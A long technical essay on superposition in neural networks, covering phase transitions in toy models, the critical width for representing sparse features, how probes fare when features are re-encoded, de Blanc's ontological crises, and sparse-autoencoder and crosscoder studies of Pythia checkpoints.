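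Part of the difficulty is that training time and sample size are different quantities. In these experiments the dataset stays fixed and the network trains on each sample thousands of times, so the posterior doesn't change while the network jumps. (Very small datasets add a complication, since single training examples can take the place of features.) According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to gradient descent. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues for using the theory on real networks but also accepts that training need not find the most probable weights.

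A rival account explains the plateaus without using a posterior. When training starts from small weights, gradient descent often passes through a series of saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still decrease in some direction, and the network becomes more complex at each one. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) summarizes research on this pattern. Researchers have proved that it occurs in linear networks and in some two-layer networks on particular data, but a proof covering all of training is still missing, especially for deeper networks. Loss would also fall as complexity rises under this account, so seeing the two move in opposite steps doesn't show which account is correct.

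### Later tests and extensions

If free energy governed training, it might also predict how long a network stays in one state before jumping to the next. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tested the hypothesis, based on an analogy with chemical reactions, that this time depends exponentially on the change in free energy between the two states. Lakkapragada trained 60 toy models of superposition for 4,500 steps each and counted a transition wherever the smoothed loss fell by at least a tenth of its total decrease.

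The fitted line sloped in the opposite direction from the prediction, although a cruder method of detecting transitions gave the predicted direction. Lakkapragada judged the experiment inconclusive. A parallel test used networks trained on modular addition, which can memorize their training examples first and generalize only later. Of 500 such networks, 168 generalized. The times they took to do so followed the predicted trend, but the fit was weak.

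The chemical analogy may explain the poor results. The speed of a reaction depends on the height of the energy barrier between two states, and the difference in energy between the states doesn't determine that height. Lakkapragada measured only the energy difference and named a method for estimating the barrier as the next step.

Work on larger systems supports parts of the picture but does not test the earlier hypothesis about polygons. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) analyses Bayes-optimal learning in wide networks, using data generated by another network. As samples accumulate, features cross a threshold one after another, the strongest first, producing a series of transitions. The sharpness of the transitions depends on the activation function, and with a single feature, a ReLU gives no transition.

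Networks may not learn features one at a time when many features share dimensions. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026), a network without superposition learned features in order of importance and reached only about the first 400 of 1,024. A network with superposition learned all 1,024 in parallel. The orderly additions in Chen and colleagues' table may therefore be typical only of very small networks.

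*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) avoids the comparison with a global posterior by treating the neighbourhood of each point on a training path as a separate small Bayesian model. λ is then useful for describing where a network is during training, whether or not the posterior would have moved there.

The most developed extension is to reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) proved a version of the free energy formula for this setting, under certain conditions on the task. They also trained a 15-layer convolutional network to guide a mouse to a piece of cheese on a grid. In the run they illustrate, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and equally likely to be anywhere on the grid in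 the rest.

The network learned in stages. At first it moved up or left with equal probability, regardless of where the cheese was. Later it headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally it went straight to the cheese. At each change, the shortfall from the best possible reward dropped sharply and the estimate of λ rose, so the opposing staircases also appear in a network far larger than the toy model. Elliott and colleagues restate the antecedent hypothesis as a conjecture, and in the November 2026 version they still list the exact relation between the posterior and gradient descent as an open problem.

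During the final stage, the mouse's behaviour hardly changed, yet the estimate of λ drifted downwards in every run. Elliott and colleagues conclude that the network was still re-encoding the same policy in its weights. This change was gradual and did not show up in the loss of reward.

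## Whether the jumps survive in wide models

The clearest jumps between shapes came from networks with one to three hidden dimensions, whereas the hidden layers of language models have thousands. In a pentagon, each feature gets interference from only four others, so moving one vector changes much of the interference the others receive. In a wide network, a feature can overlap slightly with thousands of others. The loss then depends mostly on the total size of these overlaps and very little on which pairs of features overlap, so a huge number of arrangements have almost the same loss.

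### Interference as noise

In *The Persian Rug*, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) trained toy models with between 128 and 8,192 equal features. Their models encode and decode with separate matrices, whose product takes the place of the Gram matrix. In a network with 512 features and a density of 0.045, the diagonal entries of this product were all close to 1.29 and the biases all close to −0.18. The other entries looked like random noise around zero. In larger networks, the total squared overlap also became nearly equal across features, although the individual overlaps followed no visible pattern.

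The sum of many small, independent contributions is close to a normal distribution, which has only two parameters, its mean and variance. The bias can cancel the mean, so Cowsik and colleagues could describe a whole network with three numbers: the strength of the signal, the bias and the variance of the interference. They describe the individual overlaps as irrelevant "microscopic information".

Training can set the signal strength and the bias freely, but the variance has a minimum. With the signal strength scaled to 1, it is at least

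(p/3 − p²/4)(n/m − 1)

Tight frames, which spread features equally across all directions, reach this minimum. To check that no other property mattered, Cowsik and colleagues built a tight frame by hand from a regular pattern of 1s and −1s. Its loss is essentially the same as that of the trained matrices, even though they look like noise.

Tight frames are also plentiful. *Connectivity and Irreducibility of Algebraic Varieties of Finite Unit Norm Tight Frames* (Cahill, Mixon and Strawn, 2013) proved that a continuous path of tight frames joins any two tight frames of n unit vectors in m dimensions, provided that m is at least 2 and n is at least m + 2. Not counting rotations, a typical frame can change shape in (m − 1)(n − m − 1) independent ways. This number is 0 for a simplex, 1 for four vectors in a plane, and about 4.7 million for 10,000 vectors in 500 dimensions. If the loss depended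 only on the variance of the interference, a network could move continuously between any two of these frames without the loss rising, so it would not need to jump. In small networks the loss also depends on the sign and size of each overlap, which is why a few shapes are favored.

### Representing a feature or ignoring it

Guo and colleagues asked whether a wide network represents every feature. In their main experiment, 10,000 features are equally common and important. On average, E = 50 of them are active at once, so p = 0.005, and their values when active are uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. They trained a separate network at each width for 30,000 steps, starting from random unit vectors.

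They count represented features with the participation ratio:

r = (Σ s_i²)² / Σ s_i⁴

where s_i is the length of feature i's vector. If k vectors have the same length and the rest are zero, r = k. Very short vectors hardly affect it: 3,000 vectors of length 1 and 7,000 of length 0.05 give r = 3,035.

In narrow networks, the feature vectors fell into two groups, an unrepresented group with lengths near zero and a represented group with nearly equal lengths of order 1. The biases split in the same way. Nothing in the data distinguishes the features in one group from those in the other. As the width m grew, more features joined the represented group, and above a critical width m* it contained every feature. Even the narrow networks used superposition, since the number of represented features, r, was always larger than m.

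The critical width follows from comparing two costs. Ignoring a feature costs its mean square, whatever the width:

U = (4/3) p = 0.0067

Suppose instead that the network represents all the features. Each one then receives noise from about E others, and with squared overlaps of about 1/m the noise has a variance of (4/3)E/m. A negative bias can keep this noise out of the output. Each feature is inactive on 199 inputs out of 200, so even occasional leaks add up, and the best bias is about √(2 ln(n/E)) standard deviations below zero, or 3.3 here. Longer vectors can make up for the signal that this bias removes, but only on average, because they also exaggerate the difference between weak and strong values. When the noise is small, the remaining error per feature is

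R = (2/3) p E ln(n/E) / m

The two costs are equal at m = ½ E ln(n/E), which is 132. But each added feature also makes noise for all the others, and this doubles the critical width. If the network represents only r features, the noise shrinks by a factor of r/n, so the total loss is

r (r/n) R + (n − r) U

This is lowest at r = nU/(2R), or at r = n if that formula gives more than n. The network therefore represents everything once R has fallen to half of U, which happens at

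m* = E ln(n/E) = 50 × ln 200 ≈ 265

Multiplying the number of features by ten while keeping 50 active raises m* only to 380. Doubling the number of active features raises it to 461. The required width therefore depends much more on how many features are active at once than on how many exist.

The formula is less reliable for exact numbers. The narrowest trained network that Guo and colleagues plot as fully represented has a width of 350. The derivation assumes that the noise is small, but at a width of 265 its standard deviation would be 0.5, half the average active value. The general formula also includes a factor that raises the predicted critical width when active values vary more, but in the trained networks more variation lowered it. A numerical calculation without the small-noise assumption gets this trend right and follows the measured boundary as E changes.

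### A transition without a jump

The total loss above is a parabola in r, so it has only one minimum. As the network widens, this minimum moves towards r = n and stops there. Because there is no second minimum to jump to, the fraction of represented features rises continuously to 1.

| Width | Fraction represented | Loss, compared with ignoring every feature |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| 200 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
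| 265 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 530 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1,060 | 1 | 0.125 |

These values come from the approximate formula. The loss falls linearly below the critical width and as 1/m above it. The two curves have the same slope where they meet, but the second derivative jumps, so the transition is second-order in Ziyin and Ueda's classification.

Sparsity also affects the loss differently in very narrow and wide networks. In very narrow networks, most of the loss comes from ignored features, so doubling the number of active features doubles the loss. In wide networks, each active feature adds noise to all the other active ones, and doubling their number makes the loss about 3.5 times as large.

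Two further experiments show that little of this depends on the exact directions of the vectors. In one, Guo and colleagues froze the random starting directions and trained only one shared length and one shared bias. This forces the network to represent every feature, so there is no transition, but the loss followed the same trend with width. In the other, they trained the directions and kept all the lengths equal. The directions settled into a nearly tight frame. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the variance of the overlaps in such a frame is only 10 per cent lower than for random vectors.

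The trained directions have another advantage when the number of dimensions, m, is not tiny compared with the number of features, n. Their noise has fewer large positive values, which leak through the ReLU, than large negative ones. Digons are the extreme case, because all their interference is negative. In the experiments, this asymmetry faded as m/n approached zero.

### Unequal features and weight decay

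Guo and colleagues also let the features differ in how often they are active. The i-th most common feature is active with probability proportional to i^(−ε). At ε = 0.2, the most common of 10,000 features is active about five times as often as the average feature, and the rarest about 0.8 times as often.

Larger values of ε raised the critical width because the network represents the rarest features last. A rare feature is inactive on more inputs for each input where it is active, so it needs a more negative bias to keep noise out, which makes it less worthwhile to represent. Consistent with this, rarer features in the trained networks had more negative biases and smaller shares of the hidden space. The total loss fell as ε increased, because the common features received more space and less noise.

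When ε was above about 1, the two groups of vector lengths blurred together. At ε = 2, lengths varied smoothly from common to rare features, with no clear boundary left between represented and ignored ones. Real text may be near the point where this blurring begins. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) found that the frequencies of tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process, follow a power law with an exponent close to 1.

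Guo and colleagues tested only one kind of correlation, in which the number of active features varies more than it would by chance but no pair of features is more likely to occur together than any other. This correlation also raised the critical width. Their theory doesn't cover the circles and clusters that form when particular features occur together.

Liu and colleagues had earlier used weight decay to move toy models between two similar regimes, weak and strong superposition. They applied it normally to shrink the feature vectors, or reversed it to pull their lengths towards 1, and then counted the features whose vectors were longer than 1/2. Under weak superposition this count is close to the number of dimensions, and under strong superposition it includes nearly all the features. The fraction of features above 1/2 changed smoothly with the strength of weight decay. So whether a network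 represents a rare feature can depend on how it was trained as well as on its width and data.

Under weak superposition, the loss was close to the error from ignored features, so how fast it fell with the width m depended on how quickly the feature frequencies fell off. Under strong superposition, the loss fell roughly as 1/m for a wide range of frequency distributions, since the mean squared overlap also falls as 1/m. The vectors of the most common features came close to forming an equiangular tight frame, in which every pair of vectors overlaps by the same amount apart from sign. Rarer features had shorter vectors and larger overlaps.

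Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models, treating each token as a feature. The overlaps between the models' output vectors for tokens fell roughly as 1/m, and the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as m to the power −0.91. From these results, Liu and colleagues concluded that the models are in strong superposition. However, tokens are only a convenient proxy for features. The larger models were also deeper, so the match in the loss could have more than one cause.

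Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, used the same expression, E ln(n/E), to estimate a critical width for Pythia-410M, a language model with 1,024 hidden dimensions. They counted 28,665 features in one layer, with 218 active on average, which gives a critical width of 1,065. The count comes from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits hidden vectors into features. Theirs could represent at most 32,768 features, and a larger one might have found more and given a different width. They also trained models of five widths from 128 to 1,024 to imitate the original, and the loss fell steadily as width increased. All five are narrower than the estimated critical width, so the experiment does not test the transition.

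### How this fits with the jumps in small networks

The continuous transition is in the number of features a network represents, which Guo and colleagues measured, while the first-order jumps in small networks are changes in the shape that a few vectors form. When a pentagon changes into two digons, the network loses one feature in five. Losing one feature in 10,000 changes the represented fraction by 0.0001 and the noise on each of the others by about 0.01 per cent, so the fraction would look continuous even if every feature appeared with a jump. Equal features may appear this way, because below the critical width each vector's length is either near zero or of order 1.

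The small shapes would also be too crowded in a wide model. A network that represents 10,000 features in 350 dimensions has about 29 features per dimension, compared with 2.5 for a pentagon. At that density, a polygon in two dimensions would have 57 corners, and neighbouring features would overlap by 0.99. If the same features are spread across all 350 dimensions, their typical overlap is only 0.05.

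Crowding cannot be the explanation when there are just two features per dimension. On sparse data with values between 0 and 1, digons have a loss of p²/6 per feature at this ratio. Normally distributed interference with the smallest possible variance has a loss of about p²/3 per feature, not counting leaks into inactive features. Wide networks should therefore form digons, as the 400-feature networks trained by Elhage and colleagues did.

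The largest networks that Cowsik and colleagues trained apparently did not show the jumps. They measured how far a few large overlaps dominate a feature's interference, using a quantity that equals 1 for a digon. As the number of features grew to 8,192, this quantity fell towards zero at all the densities and widths they tested. They show that their trained networks match the best arrangement with the statistical symmetry they observed, but a better arrangement without that symmetry may exist. A plausible reason that the networks did not form digons is that, from a random start, each feature would have to pair with just one of thousands of others. If so, the losses of different shapes still cross in wide networks, but training seldom reaches those shapes.

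Neither group changed the data while following a single wide network, so their results don't show whether some vectors in such a network would rearrange abruptly without changing the overall statistics.

### Recovery without one particular shape

If many arrangements have similar losses, the features should be recoverable from many of them. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* for a simplified version of the toy model. Every active feature has the value 1, and recovery means the output is positive for exactly the active features. The question is how many features can be active before recovery fails.

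For recovery to work on every set of up to k active features, each feature's squared length must be greater than the sum of its k largest positive overlaps plus the sizes of its k − 1 largest negative overlaps. This is because a single bias has to block the false signal that k active neighbours could produce through positive overlaps, while still letting through a real signal that k − 1 active neighbours could hide through negative overlaps.

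Digons and a regular pentagon of unit vectors pass this test for k = 1, and a triangle passes for k = 2. A network could therefore change from a pentagon to two digons and still recover each of the four remaining features when that feature is active alone.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues apply the test to two very different wide arrangements. The first, an equiangular tight frame, is highly ordered. With many more features than dimensions, it recovers every set of up to about √m/2 active features. The second consists of vectors drawn at random from a normal distribution, with no designed order. With high probability it recovers every set up to a size of order √(m/log n), which is a somewhat lower guarantee.

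These limits cover the worst possible sets of features, in which the overlaps all push in the harmful direction. In a typical set, positive and negative overlaps largely cancel. If features are active at random, any nearly tight frame without large overlaps recovers them with high probability, as long as the expected number of active features is at most of order m/log n. In one of the paper's examples, with 50 features in 25 dimensions, recovery is guaranteed for every set of up to three active features, but the network also recovers all six in the set illustrated.

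The limit for random sets has nearly the same form as the critical width of Guo and colleagues, since it requires m to be at least of order E log n, but its constants are much more conservative. To guarantee recovery of 50 active features out of 10,000 with 99 per cent probability, the theorem requires more than 5,800 dimensions. Part of the gap arises because the theorem requires all 10,000 outputs to be right at once, whereas a network trained on average squared error can tolerate a few mistakes. Recovering exact values is harder still, and Cowsik and colleagues find that the main source of loss in wide networks is errors in the values rather than in which features are present.

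Recovering the features requires overlaps that are small enough and spread evenly enough, which many arrangements satisfy. A wide network could change almost every entry of its Gram matrix and still recover the same features, as long as its output weights and biases changed to match.

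## Whether a concept survives a change in its encoding

A feature's "encoding" can mean the direction of its vector in the hidden space, the overlaps between that vector and the others, or whether a readout can recover the feature from the hidden state. A network can change the directions without changing the overlaps, and it can change the overlaps without changing what a readout can recover. Whether it has re-encoded a concept therefore depends on which of the three we measure.

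### Direction, overlaps and recovery

Rotating the hidden space changes the direction of every feature but leaves the overlaps between features the same. The overlaps can also change without the network losing any feature. For example, when the third of three features becomes more important than the other two, a different pair shares a dimension, but the network still recovers all three on sparse data.

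Recovery can change even when the vectors stay the same, because it also depends on the data and the readout. Shi and colleagues show this with a digon, a pair of features in one dimension. As the features become sparser, a ReLU readout explains nearly all of their variance, while a linear readout never explains more than half. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the ReLU readout explains 97 per cent of each feature's variance at a density of 0.05, but only 60 per cent at 0.5.

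Methods for comparing networks also differ in what they measure, and matching individual neurons is sensitive to feature directions. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) trained pairs of toy models from different random starts, with 64 features and 8, 16 or 32 hidden neurons. These models apply a ReLU to the hidden layer, so its axes matter. For features both networks in a pair represented, almost no neuron in one network had a counterpart in the other with a correlation above 0.5.

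Longon and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network and compared the recovered features instead of the neurons. The match rose sharply at 16 and 32 neurons but fell at 8. They suspect that the two 8-neuron networks had too few features in common.

Other scores ignore rotations but are sensitive to overlaps. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, studied two widely used ones, representational similarity analysis and linear centered kernel alignment. They proved that, for uncorrelated features of equal variance and many inputs, both scores approach the cosine similarity of the two Gram matrices:

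similarity = Σ G_ij G'_ij / √(Σ G_ij² × Σ G'_ij²)

G and G' are the Gram matrices, and the sums run over all their entries. Two networks that encode the same 1,000 features through independent random projections into 100 dimensions would score only about 0.09. A pentagon and a pair of digons score 0.88 on the four features they share, although both arrangements recover all four on sparse data.

Liu, Issa and colleagues also found that these scores can rank pairs of networks in the wrong order. Two networks that shared only some features could score higher than two more compressed networks that shared all of them. In another test, they trained pairs of networks with different random starts to compress and recover the same features. The features recovered from one network predicted the other's hidden vectors almost perfectly, provided the features were sparse enough for the width. The raw hidden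 vectors predicted each other less well.

### Reading a pentagon after it becomes two digons

The pentagon that collapses when one feature becomes rare shows how much a change in overlaps affects a fixed readout. In this example, features A to E start as unit vectors pointing to the corners of a pentagon. C is then dropped, and the other four move into two digons. A researcher might have fitted a probe to each feature in the pentagon, using the inner product of the hidden vector with that feature's direction, and kept the same probes after the change.

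| Feature | Angle in the pentagon | Angle in the digons | Turn | Signal the old probe keeps | Largest false signal, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36° | 45° | 9° | 0.99 | 0.31, 0.16 |
| B | 108° | 135° | 27° | 0.89 | 0.31, 0.45 |
| C | 180° | dropped | – | 0 | – |
| D | 252° | 225° | 27° | 0.89 | 0.31, 0.45 |
| E | 324° | 315° | 9° | 0.99 | 0.31, 0.16 |

When a feature turns, its old probe keeps a signal equal to the cosine of the angle turned. Each other feature produces a false signal equal to the cosine of the angle between its new direction and the probe. For example, B's old probe points at 108° and A now points at 45°, so A produces a false signal of cos 63° = 0.45 in B's probe.

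The old probes for B and D therefore get worse, while those for A and E get better. Suppose each probe passes its reading through a ReLU with no bias, and one feature is active at a time. At the density where the pentagon collapses, the other features are each active about 2.5 times as often as C. Relative to the error from always reading zero, the mean squared error of B's probe rises from 13 to 22 per cent, and that of A's probe falls from 19 to 2.5 per cent. Someone who monitored only A would see an improvement, even though the encoding had changed.

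B's old probe can still distinguish B from A if active features always have the value 1, using any threshold between 0.45 and 0.89. If their values vary between 0 and 1, no threshold works, because A at full strength gives the same reading as B at about half strength.

A refitted readout avoids these errors. When only one of A, B, D and E is active, probes along the four new directions, followed by a ReLU, recover it exactly.

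The example is slightly artificial because it uses unit vectors. Suppose the pentagon instead had the longer vectors and negative biases that Chen and colleagues calculated. If only the hidden vectors changed and the whole output layer stayed the same, A at full strength would produce a false reading of 0.25 for B, compared with 0.14 before. B would no longer produce any false reading for A.

The small turns also assume that the two shapes are aligned as closely as possible. If the digons all turned another 63 degrees together, B's vector would be at right angles to its old probe. The probe would then get no signal from B, although a refitted readout would work as well as before. The gradient has no component along such a rotation, because rotating the whole space leaves the loss unchanged. But features can still turn further in a real run, for example if they move into different places in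 the new shape. Adam, a widely used training method, can also rotate the arrangement because it rescales the step for each weight separately.

The opposite change, from digons to a pentagon, occurred during some of Chen and colleagues' training runs. With the same angles in reverse, a probe fixed at B's direction in the digons keeps 0.89 of B's signal but responds to the new feature, C, with a strength of 0.71, so C would look like a slightly weaker B. The old probe for D would have the same problem.

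### Kept, dropped or merged

A single transition can re-encode some features and drop or add others. The table sorts the main transitions in the toy model by what happens to the features.

| Transition | Kind | Kept and re-encoded | Dropped or gained | Merged or split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third of three features becomes the most important | Static | All three | – | – |
| One of five features becomes rare | Static | Four | One dropped | – |
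| Two equal features in one dimension become dense | Static | – | – | Both merged |
| Three correlated pairs become denser | Static | – | – | One, two, then all three pairs merged |
| Wide network becomes wider | Static, continuous | Not tracked individually | More features gained | – |
| Features jump between nonzero levels of dimensionality | Dynamical | Those that jump | – | – |
| Two digons become a pentagon | Dynamical | Four | One gained | – |
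| Two directions for six correlated features become an octahedron | Dynamical | – | – | Split into six |
| Pentagon becomes a hexagon as samples increase | Bayesian | Five | One gained | – |

Most of these transitions change which features the network distinguishes, and some also re-encode the ones it keeps. This is partly because gaining a feature lowers the loss much more than rearranging existing ones. When two digons become a pentagon, the error on the four existing features increases, and the loss falls only because the network gains a fifth. When the third of three features becomes the most important, no feature appears or disappears, and the losses of the two arrangements are almost equal near the boundary. Someone looking for re-encoding in a loss curve could therefore miss the transitions that only re-encode features.

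A feature that the network has dropped may still be present in its hidden state. Chen and colleagues observed 4-gons with dead corners, and a dead corner's vector can still have a nonzero length. If it does, a probe could recover the feature. But after the pentagon collapses, the rare feature has no vector for a probe to read. The features that Guo and colleagues call unrepresented may fall between these two cases, because their vectors are very short but not always exactly zero.

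Similarly, a probe can still detect that a merged pair of correlated features is present, but it cannot tell merged independent features apart.

### From encoding examples to encoding features

In all of these transitions, the network encodes input features both before and after the change. With little training data, it can encode something other than input features. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues trained toy models with two hidden dimensions on datasets of different sizes. Each input had 10,000 features with a sparsity of 0.999, so about ten were active in a typical example. They rescaled every example to length 1 and trained each model for 50,000 updates, each using the whole dataset.

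When the model is trained on a small dataset of T examples, the feature vectors are scattered irregularly, but the hidden vectors of the examples form a regular polygon with T corners. Henighan and colleagues applied the formula for feature dimensionality to these hidden vectors instead of the feature vectors, and found that each example had a dimensionality of 2/T, an equal share of the two hidden dimensions.

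The polygon forms because the examples behave like very sparse features. Two random examples have an active feature in common only about 1 per cent of the time, so they are nearly at right angles in the input space, and the network sees only one example at a time. Storing them exactly requires hidden vectors long enough for a negative bias to silence the neighbouring corners. For examples exactly at right angles, the squared length must be at least

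1 / (1 − cos(360°/T))

This gives a length of 1.2 for five examples and 6.8 for thirty. In the trained models, lengths peaked at around thirty examples and then fell. The training included weight decay, which works against such long vectors.

On large datasets, five features form a pentagon and the model barely represents the other 9,995. The dimensionality of the five is noticeably below 2/5, which Henighan and colleagues attribute to the many small contributions from the remaining features. Only about one example in 200 contains any of the five, so most examples lie near the centre and are barely distinguishable. The network has therefore stopped storing individual training examples and now encodes a few features that also occur in new data.

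At intermediate sizes, neither the examples nor the features form a clear shape. The average loss on new data rises before it falls again, a pattern called double descent. The loss peaks at about 1.01, so the trained model does slightly worse there than a model that always outputs zero. That model would have a loss of exactly 1, because every example has length 1.

Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, replicated the experiment and found the same three regimes, but with different numbers. The feature regime began at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000, and the loss in the middle regime reached 5,000. Neither Jermyn nor the original team could explain the differences. Marius Hobbhahn, a PhD student at the University of Tübingen, also found double descent, using a tenth as many features and a lower sparsity. He describes further experiments in *More findings on memorization and double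 descent*.

Jermyn also tested what determines the dataset size at which models switch from storing examples to representing features. Changing the strength of weight decay did not move the transition, which suggests that the weight decay penalty on storing more examples does not cause it. Models with very different sparsities all switched once each feature had appeared roughly ten times in the data. At a sparsity of 0.999, that is about 10,000 examples, between the two measured values. The pattern was less clear in models with more hidden dimensions.

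A network can also encode features and individual training examples at once. Jermyn trained a model on 30,000 examples, one of which appeared five times. The model encoded the repeated example at one corner of a pentagon and features at the other four.

The change from examples to features is a change in what is represented, rather than a new encoding of the same concepts. The small-data network has no tidy arrangement of features, and the large-data network does not represent most examples separately. Henighan and colleagues trained a separate model for each dataset size, so their results do not show that a single network would make this change if its dataset grew.

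### From toy features to concepts

Jumps during training are the best evidence that a network can re-encode a feature without losing it, because they happen within one network. When two digons become a pentagon, the network reproduces the same four features before and after the jump, with slightly more error afterward, even though the overlaps between them change abruptly. Chen and colleagues started these runs near a 4-gon, so the runs show that the change can happen but not how common it is in ordinary training. The jumps in dimensionality that Elhage and colleagues plotted are weaker evidence, because the plots do not show how well the network recovers the features.

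Static phase diagrams also give weaker support because they compare different networks. A network trained on one side of a boundary may keep its old encoding when the data change, as the digon would in Gerraty's two-feature analysis.

The toy model also makes re-encoding easier than it might be in a larger network. It encodes features with W and reads them out with Wᵀ, so any training step that turns a feature vector turns its readout by the same amount. In a network with many layers, later layers read the hidden state through their own weights. If a feature's direction changed suddenly, those layers would still read the old direction, like a probe fitted before the change, until training adjusted them. The resulting errors could slow the change, prevent it, or make it more gradual, with the feature and the later layers' weights changing together in small steps. The toy model can't be used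 to test which of these happens because it has no later layers.

It can also be hard to tell whether a feature is still the same feature after a jump. In the toy model, feature 3 is the third coordinate of the input, so it always remains the same feature. Shi and colleagues note that the features of a trained network are usually unknown, so researchers have to estimate them from its activations or weights. If the estimated features differ before and after a jump, the network's concepts may have changed, or the method may have divided the same information differently. Sparse autoencoders, for instance, can split one feature of a network into several. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature and did not commit to any.

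A network also needs more than a recoverable feature to have a concept. Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature in six levels, from the claim that the hidden state contains the feature to an account of how the network computes. A successful probe is evidence only for one of the lower levels. The higher ones require changing the feature and measuring the effect on the network's behaviour, since information that a probe can read may play no part in that behaviour. The toy network does use its features, but only to copy them to the output. To survive a change in encoding, a concept such as "dog" in a language model would also have to keep its effects on later computation, which refitting a probe cannot test.

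### Re-encoding and ontological crises

Re-encoding differs from the "ontological crisis" described in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011). An ontological crisis can occur when an agent replaces its model of the world and its goal refers to states or objects in the old model. For example, an agent might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms, it must translate the goal before it can evaluate it.

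De Blanc proposes mapping each state of the new model to a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The value of a new state is the average value of the old states it maps to. An algorithm chooses this map and one in the opposite direction so that each model predicts the other's behaviour and observations as closely as possible. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models.

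In de Blanc's example, an agent believes its corridor has four locations, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five. The best map found in ten attempts sends each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, so the goal carries over as expected. The map sends the new middle location to the two old middle locations, each with a probability of about one half. If the goal had been to stand in the second location from the left, the new middle location would therefore have about half the value of the second.

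When a network re-encodes a feature, the possible states of the world stay the same, so a goal such as "keep feature B active" means the same thing whether B points at 108 or 135 degrees. De Blanc requires that the labels on states make no difference and that two models with the same structure translate into each other exactly. Encoding the same features with different vectors relabels the states in this sense. The change can disrupt a probe fixed to the old vectors, or a goal defined by them, but refitting the readout restores the connection to the feature.

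Merging two independent features is closer to an ontological crisis. After the merger, the same hidden value can come from either feature, just as the new middle location corresponds to two old ones. So a goal that depends on only the first feature has no exact translation, and refitting the readout cannot produce one.

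## Evidence from language and image models

Elhage and colleagues doubted that the shapes and training jumps of their toy model would carry over to larger networks. Testing this in a real model means checking whether its features form shapes such as digons and pentagons, and whether its encodings move during training while the concepts persist. Both are harder to check than in the toy model, where the feature vectors are the columns of a matrix W. A language model has no such matrix, so researchers have to estimate its feature vectors.

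### Sparse autoencoders

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns from another model's hidden vectors. It turns a hidden vector h into a long list of activations z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds h from the list:

z = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + d

Each column of D is a direction in the hidden space, and together the columns form a dictionary. Training brings ĥ close to h while keeping few entries of z active. Some versions keep only the k largest activations, and others set every activation below a learned threshold to zero. The autoencoder is meant to undo the kind of packing that the toy model performs, without being given the features.

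The directions in a learned dictionary are only estimates. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Read Out* that dictionaries trained on the same data from different random starts learn partly different features.

### Looking for shapes

With a dictionary, a researcher can compute the cosine between every pair of directions and look for the values found in the toy shapes: −1 for a digon, −0.5 for a triangle, 0.31 and −0.81 for a pentagon. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found a faint hint of digons in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. One of its features marks the first token of a text and another marks repetition. Each always seemed to have an "opposite" feature.

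These features are active on about 30 and 20 per cent of tokens, which is sparse enough for digons in the toy model. But an autoencoder's activations can't be negative, so it needs two opposite directions to represent one quantity that varies above and below its average. Each pair may therefore be a single feature that the autoencoder represents as two.

The first-token feature may also show interference. Its activation is usually close to 14.7 at the first token, but it also has much smaller, uninterpretable activations at later tokens. Gao and colleagues conjecture that these come from other features whose directions overlap with its own. Any arrangement with overlapping features would produce such activations, so they support superposition in general but not any particular geometry. The circles and clusters in word data are clearer examples of geometry, but they come from correlations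 between words.

### What a failing dictionary can mean

To see whether encodings move, a researcher can fit a dictionary at one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights), freeze it, and apply it to others. If it stops fitting, some concepts may be gone, or they may still be there along new directions, like the features whose old probes got worse when the pentagon became two digons. The frozen dictionary gives the same result in both cases, so, as with those probes, only a refitted readout can tell them apart.

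A concept can also keep its direction and become more or less active. The frozen dictionary then still fits well, but its list of active features changes.

A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on several checkpoints at once, with one shared list of activations and a separate set of directions for each checkpoint. A feature is identified by the set of inputs on which it is active, so its direction can change from one checkpoint to the next.

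### Pythia's output matrix

He and colleagues applied this idea to Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. They studied the output matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The model scores a possible next token by taking the inner product of that token's row with the last hidden vector. In Pythia-160M, the smallest of the three models they studied, the matrix has 50,304 rows of 768 numbers each.

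They took 32 checkpoints between step 0 and step 143,000, subtracted the average row from each matrix and scaled all the matrices to the same overall size. The crosscoder then gave each token v one activation z for each feature f, shared by all checkpoints. At checkpoint t, the feature adds

z_vf × D_f(t)

to the token's row, where D_f(t) is the feature's direction and length at that checkpoint. The contribution counts only if it is longer than a learned threshold. A feature can therefore turn, grow, fade or vanish, but the proportions in which tokens draw on it stay fixed.

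For comparison, He and colleagues also trained ordinary sparse autoencoders on single checkpoints:

| Dictionary for Pythia-160M | Features | Variance explained | Active features per row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final checkpoint only | 8,192 | 0.79 at that checkpoint | 1,088 |
| A separate one for each checkpoint | 8,192 | 0.73 to 0.82 | 925 to 1,150 |
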